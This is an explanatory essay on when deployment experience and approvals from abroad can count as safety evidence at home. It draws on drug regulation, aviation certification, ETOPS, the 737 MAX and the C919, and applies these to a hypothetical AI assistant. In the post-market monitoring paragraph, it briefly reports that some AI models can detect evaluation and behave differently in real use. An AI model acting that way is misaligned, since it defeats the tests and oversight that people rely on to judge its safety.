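# When deployment experience abroad counts as safety evidence for AI at home

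## What can one country borrow from another's safety experience?

A drug or a piece of software usually goes on sale in one place first, and when its maker applies to sell it in the next, the authorities there have to decide what they can learn from its earlier use. Medicine regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. It now arises for AI too, because makers of AI systems also release them in one country or setting before another.

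Suppose a company launches an AI assistant in country A and applies nine months later to enter country B. Its application relies on the claim that nobody in A has come to serious harm. B's regulator has few staff and does not want to repeat work that somebody else has done well. How much weight should it give the claim?

B, the place now deciding, is *home*, and A, the place where people used the product first, is *abroad*. The nine months provide *deployment experience*, which is whatever anyone observed while the product was in real use, including how much people used it, who they were, and what harm anyone detected. "Abroad" can also be another setting in the same country. A hospital faces B's problem too if it buys a writing tool that has so far been used only in nearby offices.

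B could take over four different things from A: the decision to permit sale, the assessment, laboratory test results, and the record of use. The maker's claim concerns only the record of use. The assessment is the report in which A's reviewers weighed the evidence and gave their reasons. The test results are measurements and include no judgment about whether anyone should sell the product. These four are easy to confuse because an established product often has all of them, but many products have only one.

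Colchicine, a gout drug, was used in the United States for decades without a review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, first approved a single-ingredient oral version in 2009. The FDA's *Unapproved Drugs and Patient Harm* lists 751 reports of harm from colchicine toxicity between 1969 and 2007, including 169 deaths. When a company applied for approval, reviewers found two problems that decades of use had not made clear, according to the FDA's *Colchicine (marketed as Colcrys) Information*. Some patients on ordinary doses had died, apparently because they were also taking drugs that interact with colchicine, such as the antibiotic clarithromycin. And a much lower dose than the traditional one worked just as well, with fewer side effects. The reviewers found the interaction by reading the old reports alongside published literature and company studies, so some of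 the evidence was already in the agency's files. But the warning about interactions required that assessment, and the safer dose also required a clinical trial.

A medicine can also have a full European assessment without any record of use in Europe. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews some medicines that their makers intend for markets outside the European Union, for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, and holds them to the same standards as medicines for Europeans. Between 2004 and 2020 the agency issued 12 positive opinions on such medicines, which led to 142 authorisations in 91 countries, according to EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union*. EMA makes clear to applicants that national regulators still decide whether to authorise a medicine, so those regulators borrow only the review.

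Chemicals regulators use test data from other countries but may reach a different verdict from the same data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's test guidelines and its standards of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the result "for assessment purposes", in the OECD's words. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, and the OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the system saves around €309 million a year.

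Permission to sell a product likewise doesn't always mean that the country's own regulator assessed it. Some regulators exempt low-risk medical devices from registration, so a device can be sold there legally without any official having examined it. An approval may also rest on another country's review. If A approved a product by relying on a review by country C, and B then copies A, all three approvals rest on C's review alone.

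Suppose that, in the invented case, A's law required no review before release. B would then have only the record of use and any tests the maker ran. There would be no decision or assessment to borrow, even if the application describes the assistant as "established in A".

### Reliance and recognition

The terms for this kind of borrowing come largely from medicine. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021, Technical Report Series No. 1033, Annex 10) sets them out. Under *reliance*, an authority gives significant weight to another authority's assessment, or to other authoritative information, but reaches its own decision. Under *recognition*, it accepts the other authority's decision or certificate as sufficient, in whole or in part, and does not repeat the assessment. WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance.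 It usually needs binding legal provisions, and it should rest on evidence that meeting the foreign requirements is enough to meet the domestic ones.

Recognition can be one-way. Mexico's regulator, for example, accepts marketing approvals from certain foreign authorities without asking for the same in return. Under a *mutual recognition agreement*, each side accepts specified tests, certificates or approvals from the other. These agreements take considerable time to set up because each side normally has to establish first that the two regulatory systems are equivalent.

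Reliance comes in degrees. For the approval of a medicine, WHO outlines four pathways that require progressively more work from the relying authority. In the first, the authority only checks that the product is the one its foreign colleagues assessed. In the second, it also considers whether their conclusions apply locally, given the patients, the other medicines they take and the climate in which the tablets will be stored. In the third, it re-examines parts of the data, using the foreign report as a guide. In the fourth, it assesses the product jointly with other authorities from the start.

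Whichever pathway it picks, the relying authority remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for the decision. If the assistant injures people in B, B's regulator cannot defend its decision by saying that A had allowed the assistant. An authority that must defend a decision needs to see the assessment it relied on, and WHO names lack of access to complete assessment reports as a major barrier to reliance.

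The maker's nine months fit this scheme rather badly. WHO's definition allows authoritative information of any kind, but a company's own statement that nobody came to harm hardly qualifies unless an authority in A collected or checked the figures. B can still consider the statement, but it would then be weighing an applicant's evidence, with the usual scepticism, rather than relying on A.

Once a regulator has found a foreign authority it could rely on, it has to decide whether to trust that authority. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of device authorities, says the regulator should find out how the other authority classifies products, what makers must submit and who reviews it, how the authority enforces its rules, and how much it publishes. A regulator might accept premarket decisions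 from one country and factory inspections from another. It can also rely on a system that differs from its own if it can work around the difference. In one of IMDRF's examples, the foreign authority exempts low-risk devices from registration, so the relying regulator uses only that authority's decisions on moderate- and high-risk devices.

In another of these examples, two regulators have similar rules, but one makes manufacturers report trends in their safety data every year, while the other asks for trend data only once somebody has identified an issue. The stricter regulator recognises the other's approvals but still requires the annual figures. It would have more reason for caution if it were relying on the other country's record of use, because the value of that record depends mostly on how hard the country looks for harm. The value of an approval depends mostly on how carefully the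 reviewers worked, and a country can be good at either of these and poor at the other.

IMDRF also wants regulators to settle in advance what happens when the first country takes a product off the market. The relying regulator may keep its own approval in force, withdraw it, or decide based on the reason. To choose sensibly, it needs to be told about the withdrawal.

### What a record of use has to answer

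B has little evidence about the assistant beyond the nine months of use in A. To give that experience much weight, B needs to know whether people in A used the same product, how much they used it, whether anyone would have noticed harm, and whether conditions in the two countries are alike.

*Sameness* is the requirement that the product judged or used abroad match the one offered at home in every respect that matters to safety. WHO tells authorities to verify it in every form of reliance. For a medicine, the check covers composition, strength, intended use and manufacturing process, including the suppliers of the active ingredient. For devices, IMDRF points to the Brazilian regulator's definition of an "essentially identical" device, which covers technical specifications, the manufacturer and the results of safety and performance studies. Sameness can also be lost after approval if the two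 countries accept different changes to the product. If the assistant's maker replaced the underlying model in month six, the record of the product that B must judge is three months long. If B is to get a version with different filters, there may be no record of that version at all.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as patients treated, miles driven or conversations held. Nine months of use can mean very different amounts of exposure. If 2,000 people in A tried the assistant twice a week, they held roughly 150,000 conversations. If 20 million people used it once a day, they held more than five billion. The maker could describe both records in the same words. The kind of use also matters. If B is worried about wrong advice on drug doses, only conversations about drug doses count. Colchicine's 751 reports are a count of harm, but nobody can turn them into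 a rate without knowing how many patients took the drug. Once B knows the exposure, it can use statistics to put an upper limit on the risk that remains despite a clean record, provided that the record would have caught the harm.

That is a large proviso. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful events that are noticed and recorded, and in medicine it is low wherever the record depends on people choosing to report. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) gathered studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and calculated how many of those reactions never reached the official reporting systems. The median across 37 studies was 94%. Serious reactions were not reliably reported more often. For more serious reactions in hospital-based studies, the median was 95% unreported, or one report for every twenty reactions, and in studies of specific serious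 reactions to specific drugs it was still 85%. The true share unreported may be even higher, since an intensive search misses cases too.

There is no reason to apply the same percentages to an AI assistant, but getting a harm recorded seems to take at least as many steps. Someone who falls ill from following a bad answer has to connect the illness with a conversation from a week earlier, then report it to someone who tracks such cases.

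Low detection weakens evidence of safety more than evidence of harm. More than 100 countries share reports of suspected drug reactions in VigiBase, a WHO database, and use one another's reports to check warning signs they have spotted themselves. A cluster of reports from abroad is useful for this even if most cases went unreported. An absence of reports is much harder to use, because B first has to find out who was looking for problems.

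*Post-market monitoring* is the systematic collection of information about a product after its release. It is important for AI because tests before release take place in controlled conditions, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give these reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They also found that validated methods, best practices and common terms for such monitoring are still at an early stage, and that organisations share too little information about incidents. B should therefore ask how the maker monitored its product before treating the absence of reports as evidence of safety. If the maker relied only on a feedback button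 and a support address, the nine months of use are weak evidence, even though they include five billion conversations.

Borrowing safety experience also depends on whether conditions are alike, and a change of use can make them differ even within one country. A risk worth taking to treat malaria may not be worth taking to relieve leg cramps. Quinine had US approval for one type of malaria, but companies also sold numerous unapproved versions for leg cramps. The approved drug's label warned of life-threatening disturbances of the heart's rhythm, while many of the unapproved versions carried no such warning. The FDA received 665 reports of harm associated with quinine between 1969 and 2006, including 93 deaths. These totals do not separate malaria patients from people with cramps, so we cannot tell from them how much of the harm came from the change of use. Still, the versions the FDA later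 approved are for malaria, and they carry a boxed warning about the danger of taking the drug for cramps at night.

The hospital with its office writing tool is in a similar position. In the offices, the tool may have summarised a hundred thousand emails, and when it left something out, a colleague complained and lost ten minutes. On a ward, the same kind of omission can drop an allergy from a patient's notes. Although the software is identical, the exposure was large and people noticed the mistakes, the hospital still learns very little about whether the tool omits allergies, because hardly any of those emails mentioned one.

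## How do aviation authorities use foreign approvals and flying hours?

An airliner designed in one country usually flies in dozens of others, and each country's aviation authority has to decide how much of the original safety work to repeat. Authorities rely heavily on one another's work, but they treat foreign approvals and flying hours separately. A foreign approval can satisfy most of what a new country requires to approve a design. Flying hours count for little in that decision, but they matter a great deal when an airline wants to fly a twin-engine aircraft across an ocean.

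Before a new aircraft enters service, the aviation authority of the country where it was designed examines the design and issues a *type certificate*. The process starts from a certification basis, which lists the safety standards that apply, any special conditions for unusual features, and any exemptions. The maker then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets every item. The authority for Boeing is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Other countries typically *validate* the certificate, but they have the right to refuse or to ask for more data (Lampert and Shepardson, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 jets after Trump spat*, 2026).

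### What the second authority examines

FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out how the United States and the European Union validate each other's designs under a bilateral aviation safety agreement. Revision 7, with its first amendment, took effect on 10 June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. An application can take one of three routes, depending mostly on how unusual the design is.

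Under *acceptance*, many foreign approvals are valid at home without an application to the home authority or a certificate from it. Acceptance covers minor design changes, equipment built to agreed standards, much repair work and many replacement parts. The home authority fully recognises these approvals, but as its one safeguard it picks some from a list each year and audits the paperwork.

*Streamlined validation* is for changes that need a new home certificate but raise nothing unusual. The procedures call these changes "Basic". The home authority accepts the foreign authority's statement that the design meets home rules, does no technical work of its own, and has 15 working days to issue the certificate. Even if it suspects that the foreign authority has wrongly classed a project as Basic, it has to approve the project first and query the classification afterwards.

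New aircraft types always go through *technical validation*, and a major change to an existing type does too if it meets any of ten criteria. The criteria include new technology, a novel use of existing technology, a new exemption or special condition, and a method of showing compliance that the two authorities have not already agreed on. A change also qualifies if it involves an item on the home authority's published list of *safety emphasis items*, which are subjects it wants to examine on every aircraft of that class.

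In a technical validation, the home authority has 30 working days to ask for anything missing from the application. Its engineers then meet the maker and the foreign authority to learn how the design works and where the two sets of rules differ. For a new type, home test pilots usually fly the aircraft too, although they are not supposed to repeat the foreign authority's tests. The home authority uses what it learns to draw up a work plan listing the subjects it will examine, and does no further technical review of anything else. The foreign authority checks the design on those subjects for the home authority, using the home rules. When that work is finished, the foreign authority states in writing that the design complies, and the home authority issues its own certificate.

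Engineers at the home authority need a justification approved by their managers before they can review even one test report. Usually the justification is that the issue is new to the authority and calls for judgment, or that it has been linked to an accident or incident on a similar product.

A feature also stops counting as new technology once any part of the authority has dealt with it. If one EASA team has already handled a feature, a second team cannot call it new because its own members have never seen it. A feature that got close attention the first time it appeared can therefore get very little the third time. EASA and the FAA also want their lists of safety emphasis items to shrink as they align their methods, but they keep adding new items. EASA has added multicore processors to its list for large US aircraft, and in April 2022 the FAA added human factors to its list for European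 ones.

Flying hours play almost no part in this process. An application for a new type does not have to include a record of use, and many makers have none to offer because they seek both approvals at once. The closest requirement is that the foreign authority list any airworthiness directives (binding orders to correct an unsafe condition) that the home authority has issued, and confirm that the design now includes the fixes. Engines are a partial exception. In its list of emphasis items for US turbine engines, EASA (2019) asks for the shutdown rate of any engine meant for long flights far from an airport, and for its service experience if there is any.

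### When flying hours count

If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails, the aircraft has to reach a runway on the other. US rules have therefore long required such aircraft to stay within an hour's flying time of a suitable airport unless the FAA specifically authorised them to go farther, according to a 2003 notice on GovInfo, the US government's document site. The rules for going farther are known as ETOPS, for "extended operations".

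FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets out the design requirements. For approval based on service experience, the combination of aircraft and engine must first accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours. Each hour flown by a twin-engine aircraft adds two. The FAA may accept fewer engine-hours if there are compensating factors, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft. The total covers the world fleet, so an hour flown in Indonesia counts as much as one flown in Ohio.

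The maker must then show that engines rarely shut down in flight. The permitted shutdown rate, averaged over the previous 12 months, depends on how far from an airport the aircraft will fly.

| Longest diversion | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns at that rate in 250,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

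Under the 120-minute limit, a maker whose fleet has a rate above 0.02 must also list corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02. Both figures still appeared on 2 September 2026 in the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations.

The main fear is that a plane will lose both engines, but a young fleet can't fly enough hours to show directly that this is rare enough. In a fleet that just meets the 180-minute threshold, a plane's two engines run for a total of 16 engine-hours on an eight-hour flight, so one shuts down on about one flight in 3,100. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives a double failure about once in 50 million flights. Single shutdowns, however, are common enough to count within a year or two, and engineers understand how one could lead to disaster.

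The multiplication is valid only if the engines fail independently. Bad fuel could stop both, and so could a mechanic who makes the same mistake on each. Many of the other rules exist to prevent such shared failures. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, for instance, certain fuel pumps and valves need their own source of electrical power if the normal fuel supply depends on electricity. US rules also restrict when an airline may do the same job on both engines during one maintenance visit.

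Approval requires more than a good shutdown rate. The maker has to list every engine shutdown and every failure to give the thrust the crew wanted, with the engine's serial number and modification history, the phase of flight, the weather and the cause. It must have an effective fix for each event, unless nobody can find the cause, no fix is technically feasible or the fleet's rate is already low enough. It also has to fly the aircraft with one engine off and other important systems failed.

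Under ETOPS, the fixes go into a document that specifies the aircraft's configuration, maintenance and procedures, and the approval holds only for aircraft that meet it. An airline that has not fitted an improved part therefore cannot use the record of a fleet that has, even though the aircraft have the same model name.

Problems are much easier to detect with aircraft than with drugs, because a crew is almost certain to notice that an engine has stopped, and makers must report such failures to the authority. The FAA and EASA must each track and investigate defects in aircraft designed in its own jurisdiction, and warn the other of any unsafe condition. The authority where an imported aircraft is registered must in turn report potentially unsafe events to the authority that certified the design.

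Even after all this, no airline has permission to fly the route. The flight manual has to state that the design finding "does not constitute operational approval", and each airline must apply for that approval separately. Under the airline rules on CustomsMobile, an airline moving from 120 to 138 minutes needs a suitable list of the equipment that may be out of order at departure, and must train its mechanics, dispatchers and crews in what changes. For aircraft approved for 180 minutes, the fleet must also stay at or below 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, according to another regulation on CustomsMobile. An older report in Defense Daily put the actual rate at 0.01, or about one shutdown in every 6,200 eight-hour flights.

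A maker can also win ETOPS approval before the aircraft has carried passengers. To do so, it must show how it has dealt with relevant problems on its earlier aircraft, test the complete engine installation and take it apart afterwards, and fly simulated diversions of the maximum length. It must also track and resolve every problem that comes up. Under an approval method that combines testing with service experience, 15,000 engine-hours in service replace most of the demonstration flying but none of the other requirements. The FAA thus accepts extensive testing in place of service experience.

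### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 as the latest version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in the 1960s. On 29 October 2018 a MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight data soon showed that a faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and that software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling such a failure, but it let the MAX keep flying.

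On its previous flight, the aircraft had suffered the same fault, and that crew had coped by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. A record of use should catch a near miss like this, but Indonesia's accident investigators later found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out much of what had happened. The mechanics who cleared the aircraft for its next flight therefore didn't have a full account.

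In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected the design. It expected the fleet to grow to several thousand aircraft. The agency judged that the new instructions would contain the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day, before any other national authority, and Indonesia followed within hours. Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom followed on 12 March, and then EASA did so for the whole EU. The FAA said that day it had found no systemic problem and that no foreign authority had given it data that would justify a grounding. Canada grounded the MAX on 13 March, after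 satellite tracking suggested that the Ethiopian flight had moved in similar ways to the Lion Air MAX that crashed in October 2018. The United States grounded it the same day.

So the authority that had certified the aircraft, and knew most about it, was among the last to act. Most of the others knew little more than that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. That was enough reason to ground the type, though it would have been far too little information to approve one. They were also free to act on their own. Under the US-EU procedures, for example, each side keeps the final say over aircraft on its own register.

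The case also exposed a weakness in validation. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and the House committee's investigation found that key FAA officials did not know about the change. A home authority that focuses on what the foreign authority flagged as new or unusual will probably miss any hazard that the foreign authority missed.

Foreign authorities did much more of their own work before they let the MAX fly again. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. Canada and EASA waited until January 2021, after flying the aircraft themselves, and both set their own conditions. For instance, they allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker.

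Canada has remained cautious. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, told The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Canada had "essentially rubber-stamped" the MAX but now wants to go through US designs "like a fine-tooth comb". EASA also pays closer attention to new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X, especially their flight controls and human factors, according to Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company. The written procedures have changed less than the practice. Under Revision 7, the home authority is still meant to rely on the foreign one "to the maximum extent possible".

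### Canada and the Gulfstream jets

Canada's closer scrutiny became a trade issue in early 2026. The FAA had certified Gulfstream's G500 business jet in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025, but Canada had validated none of them. Gradek said Transport Canada, the Canadian authority, was worried about fuel freezing in severe cold. The FAA had exempted Gulfstream from its fuel-icing rule so that the company could get its certificates before dealing with the icing. Newsday (2026) reported that the FAA gave Gulfstream until the end of 2026 to do so for the G700 and G800.

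Canada had good reasons to do its own review. A new exemption is one of the triggers for closer examination between the US and the EU, and Canada's winters make fuel system icing a serious concern.

In January President Donald Trump threatened to decertify Canadian-made aircraft and put a 50% tariff on them unless Canada approved Gulfstream's jets. The president has no direct legal mandate to decertify aircraft (ch-aviation, *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft*), but the tariff threat was serious for Bombardier, Gulfstream's Canadian rival, which sells heavily in the United States. Transport Canada certified the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, 2026, *Transport Canada certifies Gulfstream G500 and G600 jets*) and the G700 and G800 eight days later.

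Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, rejected suggestions that political pressure had influenced the approvals. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026) gives his account some support. It notes that Transport Canada had approved a special condition for the G500 and G600 on 10 December 2025, before the threat, so work on the approvals was evidently already under way. But that condition concerned flight without normal electrical power, not icing, and it did not cover the newer G700 and G800. Gradek believes the threat changed Canada's position. The timing supports this view, since Canada granted four approvals within weeks of the threat, while Gulfstream still had ten months to satisfy the FAA about icing on the G700 and G800.

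The dispute makes Canada's certificate less informative to others who might rely on it. Before 2026, a third country could have taken a Canadian approval as a sign that an authority with long experience of cold had looked at the fuel system and was satisfied. Now it would have to ask what icing evidence Transport Canada had in February that it lacked in December. The approvals also did not end the pressure on Canada. CBS News' *Bombardier caught in the crossfire of escalating U.S.-Canada trade feud* reported that in September Trump threatened to stop all Bombardier sales in the United States.

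### China's C919

The C919 is a single-aisle jet that state-owned COMAC builds to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. It has been in airline service in China since May 2023. By mid-October 2026 it had carried more than 8.4 million passengers, according to a COMAC figure in Xinhua's *China's homegrown C919 aircraft secures over 200 orders at Airshow China* (2026). EASA has still not certified it.

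EASA's pilots began flying the C919 in Shanghai around the start of 2026 and put it through deliberate stalls and spins. By July they were finishing the tests, and two unnamed sources said the pilots had found "no major hardware risks" (Chen, 2026, *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet*). Flight tests are part of the third of four steps in EASA's process, and the sources warned that certification was not imminent. On 20 November, *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described Western validation as a multi-year process.

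Three years of service in China did not exempt the C919 from this testing. That record may still help show durability, which a few months of test flights cannot. At the end of May, China Southern Airlines finished its first heavy inspection of a C919, which took three weeks and 6,000 hours of labour. Mechanics removed some components for testing. Chen (2026) writes in *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch* that the results of such inspections "are expected to play a role" in convincing European regulators. EASA does not seem to have announced how much weight, if any, it will give them.

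Foreign airlines also care about the certificate. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said the C919's opportunities would grow with Western certification. The 200-odd orders at the December air show came from Chinese airlines and leasing companies. Europe may also be under political pressure over certification. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reported claims that Airbus deliveries in China were late because EASA was slow to approve the C919.

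If EASA did want to use the Chinese record, it could roughly estimate the flying hours from passenger numbers, though these are a poor measure of exposure. At 140 people per flight, 8.4 million passengers fill about 60,000 flights. If each flight lasts two hours on a twin-engine aircraft, that comes to about 240,000 engine-hours. This is close to the ETOPS minimum, so the record could be useful evidence of how often the engines shut down. It is much weaker evidence about crashes. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights before the groundings, and an equally dangerous aircraft would have about a four-in-five chance of completing 60,000 flights without one.

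## When do drug regulators accept use and trials abroad?

EASA still required flight tests of the C919 despite its years of airline service in China. Drug regulators sometimes give more weight to a product's history of use. The law lets certain non-prescription drugs and herbal medicines take a different route to market after a set number of years of use, some of which may be abroad. For most new medicines, regulators look mainly at clinical trials, and they have to decide whether results from foreign patients apply to patients at home.

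### Rules that count years of use

Most new drugs in the United States need individual approval, but many non-prescription ones do not. For each type of product, such as antacids or sunscreens, the FDA publishes a *monograph* that lists the permitted active ingredients, doses and labels. Any company may sell a product that fits the monograph without seeking approval first. An ingredient can join the list only if experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. The law also requires that people have used it "to a material extent" and "for a material time".

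The FDA long took this to mean use in the United States. That excluded foreign ingredients, because they needed individual approval before they could build up a history of American use. FDA's *Additional Criteria and Procedures for Classifying Over-the-Counter Drugs* (2002) dropped this reading. Under the resulting rule, 21 CFR 330.14, an ingredient is eligible if it has been sold without a prescription in one country for at least five continuous years and in sufficient quantity. If sales in that country were modest, the applicant may have to show sales in other countries too.

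The FDA chose five years because it thought infrequent but serious reactions needed that long to show up. One company argued that the law required either long use or wide use, but the agency rightly insisted on both. A cream used by a few thousand people for 20 years may never reach the one person in 50,000 who reacts badly to it, and six months of use by millions is too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

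The rule sets no minimum quantity. The applicant estimates the smallest number of "potential consumer exposures" by dividing total sales by the size of the largest pack. If a company has sold 12 million tablets and its largest pack holds 120, it can claim at least 100,000 exposures. This method avoids overestimating the number of packs sold, but it counts one person who bought ten packs the same as ten people who bought one each.

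The FDA also wanted to know whether the foreign users resembled Americans. It first proposed asking for details such as users' race, gender and ethnicity, but companies objected that these were hard to obtain. It settled for the ethnic make-up of each country's whole population, and suggested the CIA's *World Factbook* as a source. This is a poor substitute, because nearly all the buyers could belong to one ethnic group without the national figures showing it.

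Applicants must also describe how each country finds out about side effects, and list any country that has withdrawn the product or refused to allow its sale without a prescription. If a country allows sales only in pharmacies, the applicant must show that safety concerns are not the reason.

Meeting these criteria only makes an ingredient eligible for review. The FDA's *Time and Extent Applications for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2011) explains that the agency decides on eligibility first so that companies do not pay for studies of ineligible products and its staff do not waste time reviewing them. The agency then invites anyone to submit evidence on safety and effectiveness. The ingredient's years on sale form part of that evidence, but the FDA also expects adequate tests.

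The European Union lets years of use replace some of the tests for traditional herbal medicines. Under a 2004 directive, a maker must show 30 years of medicinal use, at least 15 of them in the EU. It then does not have to run clinical trials to prove that the remedy works, as long as the long use makes the effect plausible.

Under the directive, up to 15 years of foreign use in effect count in full, and any beyond that do not count. A remedy with 15 years of use in Germany and 15 in India qualifies, while one with ten years in Germany and 200 in India falls short. If a remedy that falls short meets the other conditions, the national authority must refer it to an EU committee of herbal medicine experts, which can still support it. According to the preamble, such cases need a careful assessment of whether the foreign use is valid and relevant.

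The preamble does not explain why the figure is 15. Home use is easier to check, and home users are more likely to share the diet and medical care of future users. But the 30 years can include sales that no authority licensed, and use of a "corresponding product" with the same active ingredients, a similar purpose and an equivalent strength. Since no one has to have monitored users for harm during that time, it is hard to see why a year of unmonitored use in Belgium should count for more than a year of monitored use in Japan.

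The EU also limits the risk by opening the simpler route only to remedies that people can use without a doctor's supervision and that they swallow, inhale or apply to the body. Makers still have to test their products' quality, because a particular factory's product could be contaminated however long people have used the plant. Authorities can demand more safety data, and the label must state that the product's claimed use is based only on long-standing use.

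### Can a regulator ignore foreign use?

In *Fmali Herb Inc v. M Heckler* (1983), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered whether a food's use abroad can count as evidence that it is safe. Fmali imported Chinese foods and wanted to sell a honey-like jelly that normally contains schizandra seed. Under US law, a food ingredient is exempt from costly testing if experts generally recognise it as safe, and for ingredients in use before 1958 they may base that view on "common use in food". In 1974 the FDA had issued a regulation that counted only common use in the United States, so evidence of long and widespread use in China was inadmissible.

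The FDA argued that it often could not verify reports of foreign use, and that differences in diet and culture made comparison impossible. The Ninth Circuit shared most of these concerns but struck down the regulation by two votes to one. It held that doubts about foreign evidence were a reason to set a demanding standard of proof, but did not justify excluding the evidence altogether, as the FDA had done. The agency's lawyer had conceded that use in a country like West Germany might be acceptable, but added that thalidomide came from there.

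Fmali won only the right to have such evidence heard. The court expected that foreign use on its own "may rarely or never be enough" to establish safety. The dissenting judge, Harry Pregerson, would have kept the regulation. He wrote that nobody can know whether an additive is safe in a foreign country without an accurate reporting system there, and that some harms take a long time to appear. Both points are true, but only some countries lack accurate reporting, so the first point supports asking how each country detects harm, as the FDA later did for non-prescription drugs.

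The agency replaced the regulation five years later. FDA's *Eligibility for Classification of Food Substances as Generally Recognized as Safe* (1988) accepts foreign use before 1958 as evidence if a second, independent source confirms its history and circumstances. The information must also be widely available in the country of use and readily available to experts in the United States. Only use as food counts, because people who took a plant as a medicine may have taken it in different amounts and for shorter periods than people who eat it.

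### Bemotrizinol

Bemotrizinol is a sunscreen ingredient that absorbs both UVA and UVB light. The EU has allowed it since 2000, according to Scientific American's *U.S. gets a new sunscreen ingredient after 27 years*. The FDA received the first US application for it on 11 April 2005 and found the ingredient eligible for review that December, according to FDA's *Status of Pending SIA Requests*. The applicant sent safety and effectiveness data in February and November 2006. The FDA did not give its verdict until November 2014, when it said it needed more data.

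The chemical company BASF had by then taken over the application. It met with the FDA in March 2015, but the status report, which records contacts into 2016, shows no new data or study plans from BASF. Another company, DSM, made a new request in September 2024 under a faster procedure that Congress created in 2020. In December 2025 the FDA proposed to accept the ingredient, and it did so on 5 June 2026.

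The foreign record caused little of this delay. Bemotrizinol took eight months to qualify for review based on its use abroad. The FDA then took eight years to assess the data, and nearly ten more passed before a company submitted what the agency had asked for.

Under the new procedure, FDA also looks at foreign use before the review starts, but it puts more weight on monitoring. The ingredient must have been on sale under comparable conditions in one of the countries listed in US law, for long enough to give reasonable assurance of safety, and under a regulator that adequately monitored side effects. DSM submitted sales information from every continent except Antarctica, covering millions of units and at least 20 years in some places. FDA's *Scientific Review Supporting Proposed Administrative Order* (2025) counted only Australia and Canada, which met the conditions because they regulate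 sunscreens as drugs, as the United States does. Most other places treat them as cosmetics.

So a quarter-century of European use did not help bemotrizinol qualify. The FDA's announcement of the final decision does not make this clear. It quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, as saying that the ingredient "has been used safely in Europe for decades". He may well be right, but Europe had not been collecting the kind of records that would show it.

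The 225 reports of harm that the FDA reviewed also came mostly from one country, through the Australian regulator's database. The FDA suggested that other countries contributed so few because makers of cosmetics generally face weaker reporting requirements than makers of drugs. The most frequent complaints were sunburn, blistering, redness, rashes and a product that did not work. Seventy-eight reports concerned children, whose problems were mostly similar. Many of these complaints are what one would expect if a sunscreen failed or someone put on too little. Most of the products also contained other sunscreen ingredients, so it is hard to tell what bemotrizinol itself did.

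DSM's four safety studies enrolled 484 healthy adults, all in the United States. In one, 176 people covered three-quarters of their skin with sunscreen four times a day for four days while researchers measured how much reached their blood. In the others, volunteers wore patches of the product for up to three weeks to test for irritation, allergy and reactions to light. For a drug that people will use for years, the international guideline that the FDA cites as the norm suggests about 1,500 people, including at least 100 who take it for a year. The FDA acknowledged that DSM's studies were much smaller and shorter than it typically expects, but judged the safety data adequate because of the "extensive post-market history" in other countries.

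That reasoning holds up fairly well for reactions that people notice quickly. Suppose bemotrizinol caused a severe skin reaction in one user in 1,000. A study of 484 people would have a better than even chance of missing it. But if a million Australians had used the ingredient, about 1,000 would have had the reaction. Even if 94% of cases went unreported, the median Hazell and Shakir found for drug reactions, the database would contain about 60 reports. Small trials and a large, imperfectly monitored market can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. But this depends on how many Australians actually used the ingredient, which can't be determined from worldwide sales figures.

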